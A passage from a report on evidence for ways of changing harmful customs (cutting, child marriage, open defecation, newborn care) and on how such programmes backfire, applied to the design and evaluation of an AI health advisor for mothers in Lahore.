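Lucia Corno and Eliana La Ferrara tested this idea in 150 villages, split into three groups of 50 according to the trial's registration. One group had meetings where posters showed the consequences of cutting. Another had meetings about "Bondo without cutting", and its participants chose the new sign themselves. The third group had neither kind of meeting.

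La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott report that after three years, girls in both groups with meetings were 7 to 8 percentage points less likely to have been cut, a fall of 23%. Corno's *Female Genital Cutting* puts the fall at 25% and says that mothers' plans to have their daughters cut fell by the same share. The research summary in CORDIS's *Harmful Traditions, Women Empowerment and Development*, a report to the European Union, mentions only the change in mothers' plans.

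By those figures, about a third of girls in the villages without meetings had been cut by then, compared with more than 80% of women in the country. Many of the girls in the trial were still young enough to be initiated later, so three years is too short to tell whether the meetings prevented cutting or only delayed it. A delay has some value if it gives a girl time to form her own view.

The new ceremony did no better than the posters, which is surprising if families keep cutting mainly to belong. Perhaps the discussion mattered more than its subject, or each approach may have reached different families, in which case combining them would do more than either alone.

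Keeping the ceremony respects what families value, but it also preserves whatever else the ceremony teaches. According to Veronika Perkova's interview, girls learn how to please their men as well as how to sing. A new sign that mothers like may also fail if the women who do the cutting lose income and standing. CORDIS describes research suggesting that these women influence how members vote, and that politicians sponsor initiations to win their support. Poorer rural women were 25% more likely to undergo cutting in an election year.

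An AI advisor cannot hold a ceremony or speak for Bondo, but it can tell a user that such alternatives exist, point her to a local organisation and help her think through what her family would want to keep. In Lahore, the evening honey may be the grandmother's way of blessing the baby or having him to herself for ten minutes. The chatbot could suggest that the grandmother keep the ten minutes and save the honey for his first birthday. The mother, who knows her, can judge whether she would accept that.

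### Paying families to wait

In Bangladesh, Nina Buchmann, Erica Field and colleagues worked with Save the Children to compare two ways of reducing child marriage. They offered some families cooking oil every few months for as long as an adolescent daughter stayed unmarried, until she turned 18. In other communities, girls joined an empowerment programme that taught them life skills and their rights.

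The oil incentive reduced child marriage, but the empowerment programme did not. The abstract of the trial's paper, *A Signal to End Child Marriage* (2023), reports that girls who could receive the incentive for two years were 19% less likely to marry before 18. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott give the figure as 19 percentage points, which would be a much larger effect. If half of girls would otherwise marry before 18, a 19% fall is about 9.5 percentage points. The smaller figure is safer to use.

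The oil was worth too little to make a family noticeably richer. The researchers think it worked by changing what grooms' families inferred from a late marriage. In their account, these families prefer brides with traditional values but cannot observe those values directly. Traditional families marry their daughters early, so every month of waiting makes a girl look less traditional, and even parents who would like to wait feel pressure to hurry. Once everyone knows that waiting earns cooking oil, a late marriage may only mean that the family wanted the oil, so waiting harms a girl's reputation less. Some girls who received no incentive also married later, which is consistent with this explanation.

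The same idea helped motorcycle taxi drivers in Kampala, who privately disliked speeding but felt other drivers expected it. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe an experiment that paid drivers to obey the law. Making the payments public gave drivers an excuse to slow down without losing face.

Payment can also insult people. In an experiment in Afghanistan, most people saw reporting absent colleagues as a moral duty, but almost 70% found it repugnant to do so for money. Teachers reported less absenteeism when they were offered money for reporting it. A grandmother who believes that honey blesses the baby might react similarly to an offer of phone credit.

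Critics object that a poor family cannot freely refuse money. That objection is strongest when the payment is large or covers a basic need, and when the family thinks the change is wrong. It is weaker against an offer of a few litres of oil for postponing something that many parents already had doubts about. The offer was open, and a family that turned it down was no worse off than before. That leaves parents more room for judgement than a campaign that offers no payment but frightens them.

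The programme meant to increase girls' power failed, while oil for their parents succeeded. Girls in these families often did not decide when they married, and a course for girls could not change who made that decision. Training in negotiation might help more. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a programme that taught adolescent girls to negotiate with their parents about school by looking for solutions that suited both sides. It did more than a traditional empowerment course, especially for girls of high ability.

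An AI advisor can tell a family about a scholarship or cash transfer and help them apply. This may be worthwhile, because scholarships for girls in Niger halved child marriage within three years. If the operator pays users directly, it has to decide how to check what they report. A mother could type "no honey today" every evening and collect the credit whether or not it was true. A camera or home visit could catch a false report, but the loss of trust would outweigh the benefit of stopping the honey.

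An advisor can easily supply an excuse that lets someone follow health advice without confronting a relative. A young wife who says "I don't want you to give him honey" is challenging her mother-in-law. She can avoid this by saying "the doctor doesn't allow it before his first birthday", which reports somebody else's rule. The chatbot can suggest that she ask the clinic to put the advice in writing. This is honest as long as the clinic does advise it.

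### Shame and disgust

Community-led total sanitation is a method of persuading villagers to stop defecating in the open. Kamal Kar, an Indian development consultant, devised it in Bangladesh around 2000, after subsidised latrines had often gone unused. A facilitator walks with villagers through the places where people defecate and asks them to map these on the ground. The facilitator often dips a hair in faeces, stirs it into a glass of water and offers the water to the villagers. When everyone refuses, the facilitator asks how many legs a fly has and where flies land before they settle on food. The aim is to disgust villagers so much that they immediately decide to build latrines themselves.

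Pickering, Djebbari and colleagues (2015) ran the most favourable trial, in 121 villages in Mali. After the campaign, 65% of households in the villages that received it had a private latrine, compared with 35% in the others. Diarrhoea among young children, the main health outcome, did not measurably fall. Children grew slightly taller and fewer were stunted, but the reasons remain uncertain.

Results elsewhere were weaker. *Scaling up sanitation* (Cameron, Olivia and Shah, 2019) found that the method increased latrine building in East Java in villages where professional agencies ran it, but achieved little or nothing where local government took over. *Encouraging sanitation investment in the developing world* (Guiteras, Levinsohn and Mobarak, 2015) found that a similar campaign in Bangladesh did not by itself increase ownership of hygienic latrines. Adding subsidies for poor households raised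 ownership by 22 percentage points among recipients and by 8.5 points among their unsubsidised neighbours.

The worst abuses happened after the first meeting, when officials and neighbours enforced the village's decision. Liz Chatterjee, writing in *The Guardian* in 2011, described a campaign in the Indian state of Karnataka in which squads threw stones at people who were defecating. Others photographed women and displayed the pictures. A local official boasted of locking people out of their houses until they signed a contract to build a toilet. We can't tell from such reports how common this treatment was, but the method makes it more likely because it relies on villagers to put pressure on the last few households to comply and gives those households little protection.

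Defenders make the serious argument that neighbours have a right to object to a family defecating in the open because it puts their children at risk, whereas an outsider has no such right to object to what an adult eats. Kar's supporters also say that good facilitators don't insult anyone and that villagers reach their own conclusions. They regard stones and confiscated keys as violations of the method.

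Causing disgust is different from humiliating people. The glass of water demonstrates something true, and disgust is a fitting response to it. Displaying a photograph of a woman squatting in a field adds no information about germs. It makes her afraid of what people will think of her, and that fear works whether or not her family can afford a latrine. The Bangladeshi trial suggests that many poor families could not afford one. Shaming those families punishes them for being poor, and their neighbours' claim to clean surroundings is a much better reason to subsidise latrines than to shame people who lack them.

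Programmes can make good conduct visible without exposing anyone. In Sierra Leone, clinics gave children coloured bracelets when they had their vaccinations on time. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott report that children were 9 percentage points more likely to complete the routine course before their first birthday. This is gentler than a squad with stones, but it still creates some pressure, because a child without a bracelet stands out when nearly every other child wears one.

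Shame gets most of its force from a watching community, which an AI advisor lacks. An operator could recreate that audience with leaderboards or by messaging relatives about a user's progress, but should do neither unless the user asks. The chatbot can also shame a user in private, for example by asking what kind of mother would take such a risk. She can escape that by closing the chat, and she may not come back when the baby is ill. The advisor can legitimately describe how the harm happens, even if the description is unpleasant, as long as it doesn't comment on the user's character.

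### Groups that choose their own problems

The best evidence that group discussion can save lives comes from women's groups in South Asia and Africa. A local woman, who needs no medical training, leads monthly meetings, often with picture cards and stories. The members discuss what goes wrong in pregnancy and after birth, choose the problems that matter most to them, plan what to do, try it and judge how it went. One group may set up a fund for emergency transport, while another makes clean delivery kits.

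*Women's groups practising participatory learning and action* (Prost, Colbourn and colleagues, 2013) combined seven randomised trials from Nepal, India, Bangladesh and Malawi, covering more than 119,000 births. Newborn deaths were 23% lower in areas with women's groups, with a margin of error from about 10% to 35%. Deaths of mothers were 37% lower, but that estimate is much less certain because these deaths are rarer.

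Results varied widely between the trials. The first trial in Bangladesh found no clear effect on newborn deaths, and neither did a trial in the slums of Mumbai. Attendance seems to explain much of this variation. In the four trials where at least 30% of pregnant women joined a group, newborn deaths fell by 33%. When researchers in Bangladesh tried again with far more groups for the same population, deaths fell by 38%. But attendance was not randomly assigned, so places where women readily join groups may differ in other ways. Mumbai also had hospitals nearby, which left less for a group to improve.

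A trial in Shivgarh, in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, combined village meetings with home visits. Vishwajeet Kumar and colleagues (2008) first studied how families cared for newborns and why, then based their advice on what they learned. Workers encouraged families to hold babies against the skin to keep them warm, breastfeed early and keep the cord clean. They spoke to mothers-in-law, husbands and neighbours as well as mothers. Newborn deaths fell by 54% compared with villages that had only the usual services.

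That is an extraordinary result for advice and support, and planners should not expect to repeat it. Newborn deaths were very common in Shivgarh to begin with, and a dedicated research team ran the programme. Newhints, a large trial of home visits run through Ghana's ordinary health service, found only an 8% fall, which could be due to chance. Another trial, in Mirzapur, Bangladesh, found no significant reduction. The results of women's groups have been somewhat easier to repeat elsewhere. When the government of Jharkhand, in eastern India, expanded the groups across the state, an evaluation by Nair and colleagues (2021) found 24% fewer newborn deaths, though it did not assign districts at random.

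Discussion can change both care and attitudes. In the Indian state of Haryana, secondary school classes discussed gender equality for 45 minutes every three weeks for two and a half years. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott report that support for equality rose by 0.18 standard deviations and that almost all the gain remained two years later. Boys also said they did more housework. The rise in support was about the size of the Egyptian film's effect. It took far longer to achieve, but researchers also tracked it for longer.

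Group discussion has its own ethical problems. The facilitator's cards limit which problems come up, and a confident member can dominate the other members. A young wife may not speak freely if her mother-in-law is in the room, or may not get permission to come at all. Still, a group can reject the organisers' preferred solution more easily than a television audience or a village where people are being watched.

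An AI advisor cannot reproduce a group by asking one woman the group's questions, because women in a group also lend each other money and give each other confidence. The advisor might do more good by helping the group's facilitator, for example by answering medical questions that arise in a meeting or preparing material in the local language. With a single user, it can follow the order of a group discussion, starting with her own account of the problem and ending with her judgement of whether the plan worked. The mother in Lahore could also show her mother-in-law the chat, if she wants to, and let her ask questions. No trial has yet shown that using an AI advisor in any of these ways saves lives.

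### Effect, durability and respect

The effects in this table are on different outcomes, so their sizes cannot be used to rank the methods. For example, a modest fall in deaths matters more than a large change in survey answers.

| Method | Main result | Durability | Respect for the person's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific information | 28% fewer girls became pregnant (Kenya) | Effect measured over one year; in Botswana most of the knowledge had gone by then | High, if it includes every realistic option |
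| Drama | Opposition to FGC up 0.19 standard deviations (Egypt) | Two weeks; weaker evidence at six to seven months | Medium; higher when both sides get a fair hearing |
| Changed ritual | 23% fewer girls cut (Sierra Leone) | Three years; may be partly a delay | High for mothers; depends on the family for girls |
| Money | 19% fewer marriages before 18 (Bangladesh) | Lasts for each girl who reaches 18 unmarried | Fairly high, if the offer is open and modest |
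| Shame | Latrines in 65% of households against 35% (Mali) | A year or so | Low |
| Group discussion | 23% fewer newborn deaths (seven trials) | Usually two or three years, while the groups were meeting | High, if members can disagree |

Trials that tested two methods side by side are a better guide than comparisons across countries. In Kenya, a lesson that told girls more of the truth worked better than one that withheld it. In rural Bangladesh, help with the cost of a latrine achieved what social pressure alone had not. A respectful approach also did well in Sierra Leone, where families who kept their ceremony changed as much as those who heard only about harms. But in the trial of child marriage, a programme to strengthen girls' own judgement failed, while an incentive for their parents succeeded.

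On this evidence, most effective methods are respectful, plausibly because people know things about their lives that planners don't, such as who controls the money and which boyfriends are realistic options. A method that lets people decide for themselves makes use of that knowledge. The pattern may also partly reflect which programmes researchers agree to test, since ethics committees would be very unlikely to approve a trial of squads that throw stones at people.

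The two sometimes conflict. The campaign in Mali nearly doubled the share of households with latrines, and nobody has shown that a polite talk about germs would have done the same. A frightening film with no counter-arguments might well stop more parents this year than a fair one. When the two conflict, how far to go depends on the mandate. A programme that protects other people from grave harm can press harder, as long as it doesn't humiliate anyone. Where an adult risks mainly her own health, the operator should accept the smaller effect.

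An AI advisor has less reason than most programmes to choose a harsher method such as shame, because it cannot offer a subsidy to the family it has shamed and will not be there when the neighbours start to enforce its advice.

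## Foreseeing backfire and loss of trust

An honest and respectful method makes backfire less likely, but people may still respond in ways the operator did not plan for. Stratil (2024) distinguishes paradoxical effects, in which a public health programme worsens the problem it was meant to solve, from effects on something unrelated. The Bangladeshi tubewells, for example, reduced deaths from diarrhoea but exposed an estimated 40 million people to arsenic.

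"Backfire" covers several different processes. A teenager who resents a lecture and a village that stops trusting its clinic, for example, need different remedies. The evidence also ranges from randomised trials to what people remembered decades later.

### Advertisements that may have made drugs look normal

Between 1998 and 2004, the US government spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which advertised to people aged 9 to 18 on television, radio and elsewhere. *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) summarises the evaluation that Congress required. Researchers interviewed a nationally representative sample in four rounds, starting with 8,117 young people and ending with 5,126. The campaign reached them, since the typical respondent recalled two or three anti-drug messages a week.

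The campaign covered the whole country, so there was no control group. The evaluators instead compared young people who had not been using marijuana and recalled many advertisements with those who recalled few, adjusting for other differences between the groups. In the same round of interviews, the two groups held much the same views. By the next round, 78.4% of those who had seen 12 or more advertisements a month said they definitely intended to avoid marijuana, compared with 82.3% of those who had seen fewer than four.

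The evidence on actual drug use is weaker. More exposure was associated with slightly more first use between the last two rounds. Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes the US government's auditors as saying that, over the whole campaign, this link was significant only in some groups, such as girls. Overall marijuana use did not change between 2000 and 2004.

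Young people who are already curious about drugs may notice and remember more advertisements about them. The evaluators adjusted for earlier attitudes, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. The campaign had no detectable benefit and may have done a little harm.

Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that so many warnings may have made drug use seem common, leading some viewers to conclude that their friends were using marijuana. The official evaluation, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, also calls this possible. Another explanation is reactance, in which people want a choice more when they feel that somebody is taking it away. The evaluation cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody randomly assigned young people to different versions of the message.

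The advertisements may also have affected people differently. *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 2,993 adolescents saw some of the advertisements. Liking them was associated with less cannabis use a year later, but only among adolescents who already used it. The users who liked the advertisements may have done so because they were already thinking of stopping.

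### Prison visits that increased crime

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began a programme called Scared Straight, in which they gave visiting teenagers aggressive talks about prison, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after a visit, but it had no comparison group. More than 30 other places soon copied the idea.

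Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* reviews nine American trials with 946 young people. Researchers assigned them to a prison visit or no programme, either at random or by a similar method such as odd and even file numbers. In the seven trials with usable figures, a visit multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68, with a margin of error from 1.20 to 2.36. If 40 of every 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 53 would offend after one.

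The trials were not designed to show why the visits did harm, as Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013) acknowledge in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, the full version of the same review. Many people assume that the harm came from contact with criminals or other delinquents, which is plausible. The reviewers first suspected the brutal talks, but one of the worst results came from a tour of a Michigan reformatory where prisoners gave no talk.

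Two evaluators of a similar programme in Oklahoma objected that if a two-hour visit is too short to reform a teenager, it is also too short to turn one into a criminal. That is a fair reason to doubt any single small trial, but it is less convincing against seven trials that all point towards harm, some only slightly. The documentary's producer also says that the programme has changed since the last of these trials, in 1992. It may have, but no randomised trial has tested the newer version. Petrosino and colleagues report that officials in California responded to a discouraging evaluation by ending the evaluation and keeping the programme.

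### A ban that girls defied

In April 1956 a council of male leaders in Meru, in central Kenya, unanimously banned excision, a form of FGC. Thomas (1996), in *‘Ngaitana (I will circumcise myself)’*, reports that a British district commissioner had proposed the ban during the Mau Mau rebellion against colonial rule. One former headman told her that nobody could argue with the authorities at the time. Martha Kanini, the only woman on a second council that endorsed the ban, recalled that the commissioner had told her not to speak.

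Girls defied the ban by going into the bush and cutting each other with razor blades. Their elders mockingly named them *Ngaitana*, "I will circumcise myself". Over three years the authorities charged more than 2,400 people, about a third of whom were the girls themselves, and guards burned some families' homes. Many girls made only shallow cuts, but older women often cut them again to complete the procedure. The first girls to take part were about 13 or 14, but girls of eight or younger joined as the movement spread.

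Many of the people Thomas interviewed said that the ban had encouraged excision. One of them, the former headman, thought fewer girls would have undergone it without the ban, because Christianity was spreading quickly. These are memories from decades later, and there is no similar district without a ban to compare with Meru. Nearly every girl there already expected to undergo excision, so the ban could hardly have raised the total much at first. Its clearer effect was that girls underwent excision secretly and without the older women's teaching. Some also underwent it years earlier, at eight for example, which left their families less time to change their minds.

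Anger at foreigners was probably only part of the reason. Nearly all the people Thomas interviewed denied a direct connection with the rebellion. They described taunts and beatings from girls who had already undergone excision, encouragement from grandmothers, and a wish to become women. Women ran the ceremony, and the men who passed the ban had no authority over it. Meru is therefore good evidence against banning a practice without involving the people who keep it going, but weaker evidence against laws that such people have campaigned for.

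### When families find a substitute

An Egyptian mother who hears that female genital cutting can cause bleeding and infection may decide to have a doctor do it. The United Nations Population Fund's *When health workers harm* (2019) quotes an expert who says that doctors perform about 75% of the cutting in Egypt. It suggests that campaigns about the dangers may have helped move the practice into clinics.

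This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the change the campaigns caused. Modrek and Sieverding note in *Mother, Daughter, Doctor* that cutting was becoming less common while doctors and nurses performed a growing share of it. That share can rise even if doctors cut no more girls than before. Suppose families have 90 of every 100 girls cut, half of them by doctors. If some families who used traditional cutters then stop, and the number falls to 60, doctors still cut 45 girls, but their share rises from 50% to 75%.

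There is better evidence for a different substitute from the Egyptian radio campaign that reduced cutting by 13%. In *Female Genital Cutting and Bride Price*, Khalifa (2022) finds that families who gave up cutting turned to virginity examinations before marriage and married their daughters younger. She compared girls who were under 15 when the broadcasts began with older women from the same villages, then compared that gap between villages that could and could not receive the signal. She argues that cutting had served as a sign of chastity to grooms' families, so parents who gave it up needed another.

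The estimates for these substitutes assume that the broadcasts affected marriage only by reducing cutting. They would be wrong if the broadcasts also changed listeners' views on marriage. Still, the result shows why a campaign should measure more than the practice it targets. A girl who escapes cutting but marries at 15 may not be better off, even though her parents believed the health message and acted on it.

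### Distrust that spreads to other services

In 2011 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran a sham vaccination drive in Abbottabad, Pakistan, to try to obtain DNA from children in the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. *The Guardian* exposed the operation that July, two months after American forces killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban already claimed that vaccines would sterilise Muslim girls and accused health workers of spying, and the exposure gave them a true story to support the spying accusation.

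*In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022) compared children born before and after the disclosure in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann expected the Taliban's message to persuade more parents where that support was strong. Vaccination rates in districts near the top of the range of support fell by 23% to 39% relative to those near the bottom. This is a difference between districts, not an estimate of the fall across Pakistan.

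Other details support distrust as the explanation. The researchers report in a summary for the Cato Institute that parents also became less likely to consult formal health workers when a child was ill. Vaccination fell more among girls than boys, which fits the sterilisation rumour. The change in the number of vaccination drives did not differ between the two kinds of district, so a shortage of vaccines is an unlikely cause. But the disclosure and the Taliban's propaganda came at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects.

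Distrust of medicine can apparently last for generations. From 1921 to 1956, French colonial governments in central Africa sent teams from village to village to treat and prevent sleeping sickness, a deadly disease spread by tsetse flies. The teams examined people by force and injected them with drugs of doubtful value that could cause blindness, gangrene or death. In *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, Lowes and Montero (2021) used military archives to find how often the teams had visited each area of what are now five countries, then looked at health surveys from recent decades.

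The share of nine standard vaccinations that children had received was 5.8 percentage points lower in areas with 15 years of visits (the average) than in unvisited areas. The average child had received about half of the nine. Refusals of a free blood test were 5.4 points higher, a large difference when under 5% of people refused overall.

The teams may have gone to places that already distrusted outsiders. Growing cassava brings people into contact with tsetse flies, so the teams made more visits to areas where cassava grows well relative to millet. When Lowes and Montero used only the differences in visits that the soil predicted, the estimates rose to 12.5 points for vaccination and 8.2 for refusals. The soil might affect health in some other way, but it did not predict either outcome just across the old border in British Cameroon, which never had the campaigns.

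The distrust seems confined to medicine. People in heavily visited areas trusted their neighbours, the police and local government about as much as people elsewhere did. The World Bank's health projects were rated worse there, but its other projects were not.

People whose grandparents had endured forced injections had some reason to be wary of needles, and Pakistani parents had some reason to wonder who had sent the vaccinator, so their distrust was not simply ignorance. It harmed children who needed vaccines and health workers who had deceived nobody. Ahmadu and colleagues describe a similar process when they complain that anti-FGC campaigns drive families away from clinics, though the evidence about its size is much weaker.

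### Does correcting a falsehood strengthen it?

People often confuse these cases with the narrower claim that correcting a false belief strengthens it. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made this claim famous in 2010. In their experiments, conservatives who read a correction stating that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction were more likely to believe that it had (Poynter, 2016).

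Backfire like this is not typical. If it were, an advisor would have good reason to keep quiet about honey. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues, choosing divisive subjects where they thought backfire was most likely. No correction made people more convinced of the falsehood. An earlier draft, which Poynter describes, covered 36 issues and found the effect on only one, the Iraqi weapons.

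Nyhan himself now thinks that researchers and journalists made too much of the original result. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he concludes that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

Unreliable survey questions can also produce an apparent backfire. *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) found that backfire appeared more often on questions that people answer inconsistently from one occasion to the next. Suppose 30% of people who read no correction rate a false claim as more believable the second time they are asked, because their answers vary. If 20% do so after reading a correction, a careless analyst could report that the correction backfired for one person in five, when it actually reduced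 the share of people whose belief rose.

There is no good evidence that a plain correction would usually strengthen a grandmother's faith in honey, although most of this research concerns American politics, and her belief may be more personal than a voter's view of Iraq. People are more likely to forget what they are told. Within a year, pupils in the Botswana trial had forgotten most of what they had learned.

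The harms described earlier can happen even when people accept the facts. Egyptian parents accepted that cutting was dangerous and found substitutes. Pakistani parents learned something true about the CIA. Since studies have failed to replicate factual backfire, there is good reason to mention botulism, but nagging the mother, hiding who is advising her or ignoring what the family will do next can still do harm.

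### How Ebola burials became acceptable

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Lowes and Montero note that accounts of the outbreak include distrust of medical workers among the obstacles to containing it. Burials caused especially painful conflict, because the body of someone who has died of Ebola is highly infectious and families in the region customarily washed and touched their dead. WHO estimated in November 2014 that at least a fifth of infections happened during burials.

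At first, teams in protective suits often took bodies away in bags, and some relatives never learned where the grave was. In Monrovia, the Liberian capital, the government ordered cremation, which went against most families' customs. Some families hid their sick relatives or buried the dead at night, and people in several places attacked the teams.

WHO then published a new procedure, developed with the Red Cross and with Christian and Muslim organisations. Burial teams were to greet the family before putting on protective suits, explain what they would do and wait for the family's agreement. Relatives could choose clothes for the dead person, help to dig the grave and pray beside it with their own priest or imam. For a Muslim, the team could wrap the body in a white shroud and perform dry ablution instead of washing it. Islam already allows dry ablution when water is unavailable or unsafe.

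The procedure still forbade relatives to touch the body, because touching it spread the disease. Prayers and a marked grave carried no such risk, and the early teams had left them out only because they had not asked what mattered to the family. The religious leaders knew which parts of a funeral their faith required and which it could adapt, and neither an epidemiologist nor a chatbot could have worked that out alone.

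Amanda Tiffany and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the Red Cross's safe burials prevented between about 1,400 and 10,500 infections. The range is wide because little is known about what would have happened at each funeral otherwise. The estimate compares safe burials with unsafe ones, so it doesn't measure how much the respectful changes added. Treatment centres were opening at the same time, and some chiefs were fining families who buried their dead in secret. The main evidence for the new procedure is reports from burial teams and anthropologists that families became more willing to call for help.

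Families need to see something change before they have a reason to trust again. A better leaflet about the old procedure would still have left relatives without a grave to visit.

### What carries over to AI advisors

The lesson about substitution probably applies best to AI advisors, because people replace one practice with another at home after the conversation ends, whoever gave the advice. A mother who stops giving her baby honey still has a baby who won't settle, and she may try something else. Direct evidence is scarce, since AI trials usually measure opinions or intentions, not what people start doing instead.

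Some evidence suggests that people resist pressure from a chatbot. Appeals to fear or guilt seemed to put people off in Google DeepMind's experiments, though this was only a correlation. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people were less willing to return to the disapproving chatbot. People may therefore stop using an advisor that scolds them.

A chatbot could also make a practice look common. Telling the mother that plenty of families give newborns honey is kind and may well be true, but she could take it to mean that honey is safe. It would be better to reassure her about herself, for example by saying that many careful parents have never heard of infant botulism. No trial has yet shown that this difference in wording matters in a conversation with an AI advisor.

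Distrust of an AI advisor might spread to clinics, but this is conjecture. The closest study, *Power, paradox and pessimism*, describes how digital health technology in primary care can upset relations between patients and health professionals, but it is not about AI advisors. The charity in Lahore still has reason to take the risk seriously, because many Pakistanis know that a foreign agency once used a health service as cover for spying. A breastfeeding campaign is nothing like that, but a newspaper could still truthfully report that a free baby-care chatbot had a hidden aim, unless the chatbot tells each mother at the start who runs it and why.

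The scale of AI could make such a scandal worse. If several charities build their services on the same model and one deceives people, users may distrust them all. Or they may blame only that charity, much as people in central Africa distrusted only medicine. Nobody has tested either possibility.

Harmful contact is unlikely while an advisor talks to one person at a time, but it becomes a risk if the operator adds group chats, such as one for teenagers who want to stop taking drugs. Defiance like that in Meru also seems less likely, because a chatbot cannot fine anyone or burn a house. However, a government chatbot that answers every mention of a custom with a reminder of the law might teach people to keep quiet about the custom, and the chatbot could then no longer help a girl at risk.

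### Writing down how the advice could do harm

Programme designers often draw a logic model, a diagram of how their activities should lead to the result they want. A dark logic model sets out each step by which the programme could plausibly hurt people. Designers write it before launch so that they can change the plan or at least know what to watch for.

The Young People's Development Programme in England offered mentoring, sport and arts activities to teenagers aged 13 to 15, partly to prevent pregnancies. Evaluators compared 27 sites that had the programme with 27 similar sites that did not. Girls in the programme had nearly four times as many pregnancies as the comparison girls. The sites were not chosen at random and many teenagers dropped out of the study, so the true effect may be smaller. The evaluators had not expected harm and had collected no data that could explain it. They later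 suspected that staff trying to meet recruitment targets had filled places with pupils whose schools sent them there instead of to lessons. Those pupils may have felt that adults had marked them as troublemakers.

This neglect was common. By April 2014, the main British funder of public health evaluations had published 43 study plans that gave enough detail to check. Fourteen did not mention harm, and only one included an investigation of how harm might come about.

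To find plausible pathways, designers can ask how staff and users will pursue their own aims under the programme's rules. They can look for similar programmes that did harm and check what those had in common with theirs. They should also ask people who know the place, as the burial teams eventually did. For the Lahore charity, a conversation with a few young mothers and grandmothers might produce a list like this:

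| What happens first | How it could do harm | Early sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mother repeats the chatbot's words to her mother-in-law | The older woman feels insulted and takes the phone away, so the mother has no advice when the baby has a fever | Users who mention an angry relative stop writing, or ask how to delete a chat |
| The family gives up honey | Somebody calms the baby with unsafe sugar water or a sedative syrup | Users ask what else will settle him |
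| The chatbot repeats its warning every evening | The mother stops mentioning family customs, including more dangerous ones | Fewer users mention customs, while clinics still see the same problems |
| A newspaper reveals who set the chatbot's goal | Neighbours begin to doubt the clinic's vaccines | Users and patients ask who is really behind the service |

A long list of remote dangers would be no more useful than having no list, so the charity should keep only the pathways that are likely or grave. It should then try to interrupt each one at the step that is easiest to prevent. For the first row, the chatbot could ask how the mother-in-law might take the news before suggesting what to say. For the second, it could warn about honey and offer a safe way to settle the baby in the same reply.

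A few hundred early conversations without trouble are only weak evidence that an AI advisor is safe. If none of n users comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, by a standard 95% rule. With 300 users, that is 1%, or 10,000 people in a service that reaches a million. The rule also works only if the operator hears about every case, and the users most at risk may be unable to report harm because they have lost their phones.

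The operator can count most of these signs without staff reading private conversations, and should tell users that it counts them. Before launch, it should also decide what would make it stop the programme and who has the authority to do so. Otherwise a bad result may end the evaluation instead of the programme, as happened in California. For example, the charity might randomly assign each mother one of two wordings of the honey warning. If mothers who get one wording are clearly more likely to leave the service within a week, a named member of staff would withdraw that wording and ask local health workers what had upset the mothers.

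## Measuring whether people end up better off

A chatbot can warn the mother in Lahore accurately and keep her trust, but her baby is no safer if his grandmother gives him the honey while his mother sleeps. Advice helps only if the person uses the advisor, understands the answer, acts on it and benefits from doing so. AI trials have found failures at each step, so success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next.

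Development researchers have organised these checks into four levels. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which grew out of discussions among 30 specialists, puts a question at each:

1. Model: does the system answer as intended?
2. Product: do people start using it and come back?
3. User: does it change what they know, feel and do?
4. Impact: does it improve outcomes such as health, learning or income?

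FarmerChat, an AI service that has advised about 1.6 million small farmers in six countries, does not yet have results at the fourth level. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, co-written by the head of the organisation that makes FarmerChat, reports that extra training raised the share of correct answers the model retrieved on one crop-advice test from 0.26 to just over 0.5. Dropping a lengthy registration form increased completed sign-ups by 21%. In a Kenyan survey, about seven in ten users said they had acted on the advice, but farmers who answer a survey about an app are probably keener than most, and they can lose money by acting on poor advice. Randomised trials are still running, so nobody yet knows whether harvests or incomes rose.

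Tests of the model alone cost the least but provide the weakest evidence. Laypeople who used language models to identify medical conditions did far worse than the models alone. The playbook's minimum for this first level of testing is 30 to 50 sample conversations with ideal answers. Even if a chatbot handles all 50 correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 6%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to early users.

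Researchers disagree about when to test the fourth level. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders not to ask for impact evaluations too early. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends running one as soon as the product works as expected, then improving the product through smaller experiments. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* (2024) ties the amount of evaluation effort to the level of risk, which seems the best way to settle the question. A service that tells parents what to feed a newborn should be tested for its effects on babies before it reaches a million families, but a recipe service can be tested later.

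### Two trials of vaccine chatbots

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes almost all cervical cancer, and a vaccine given in adolescence prevents most of it. Two randomised trials tested whether a chatbot could persuade parents to vaccinate their children, and the results seem to conflict.

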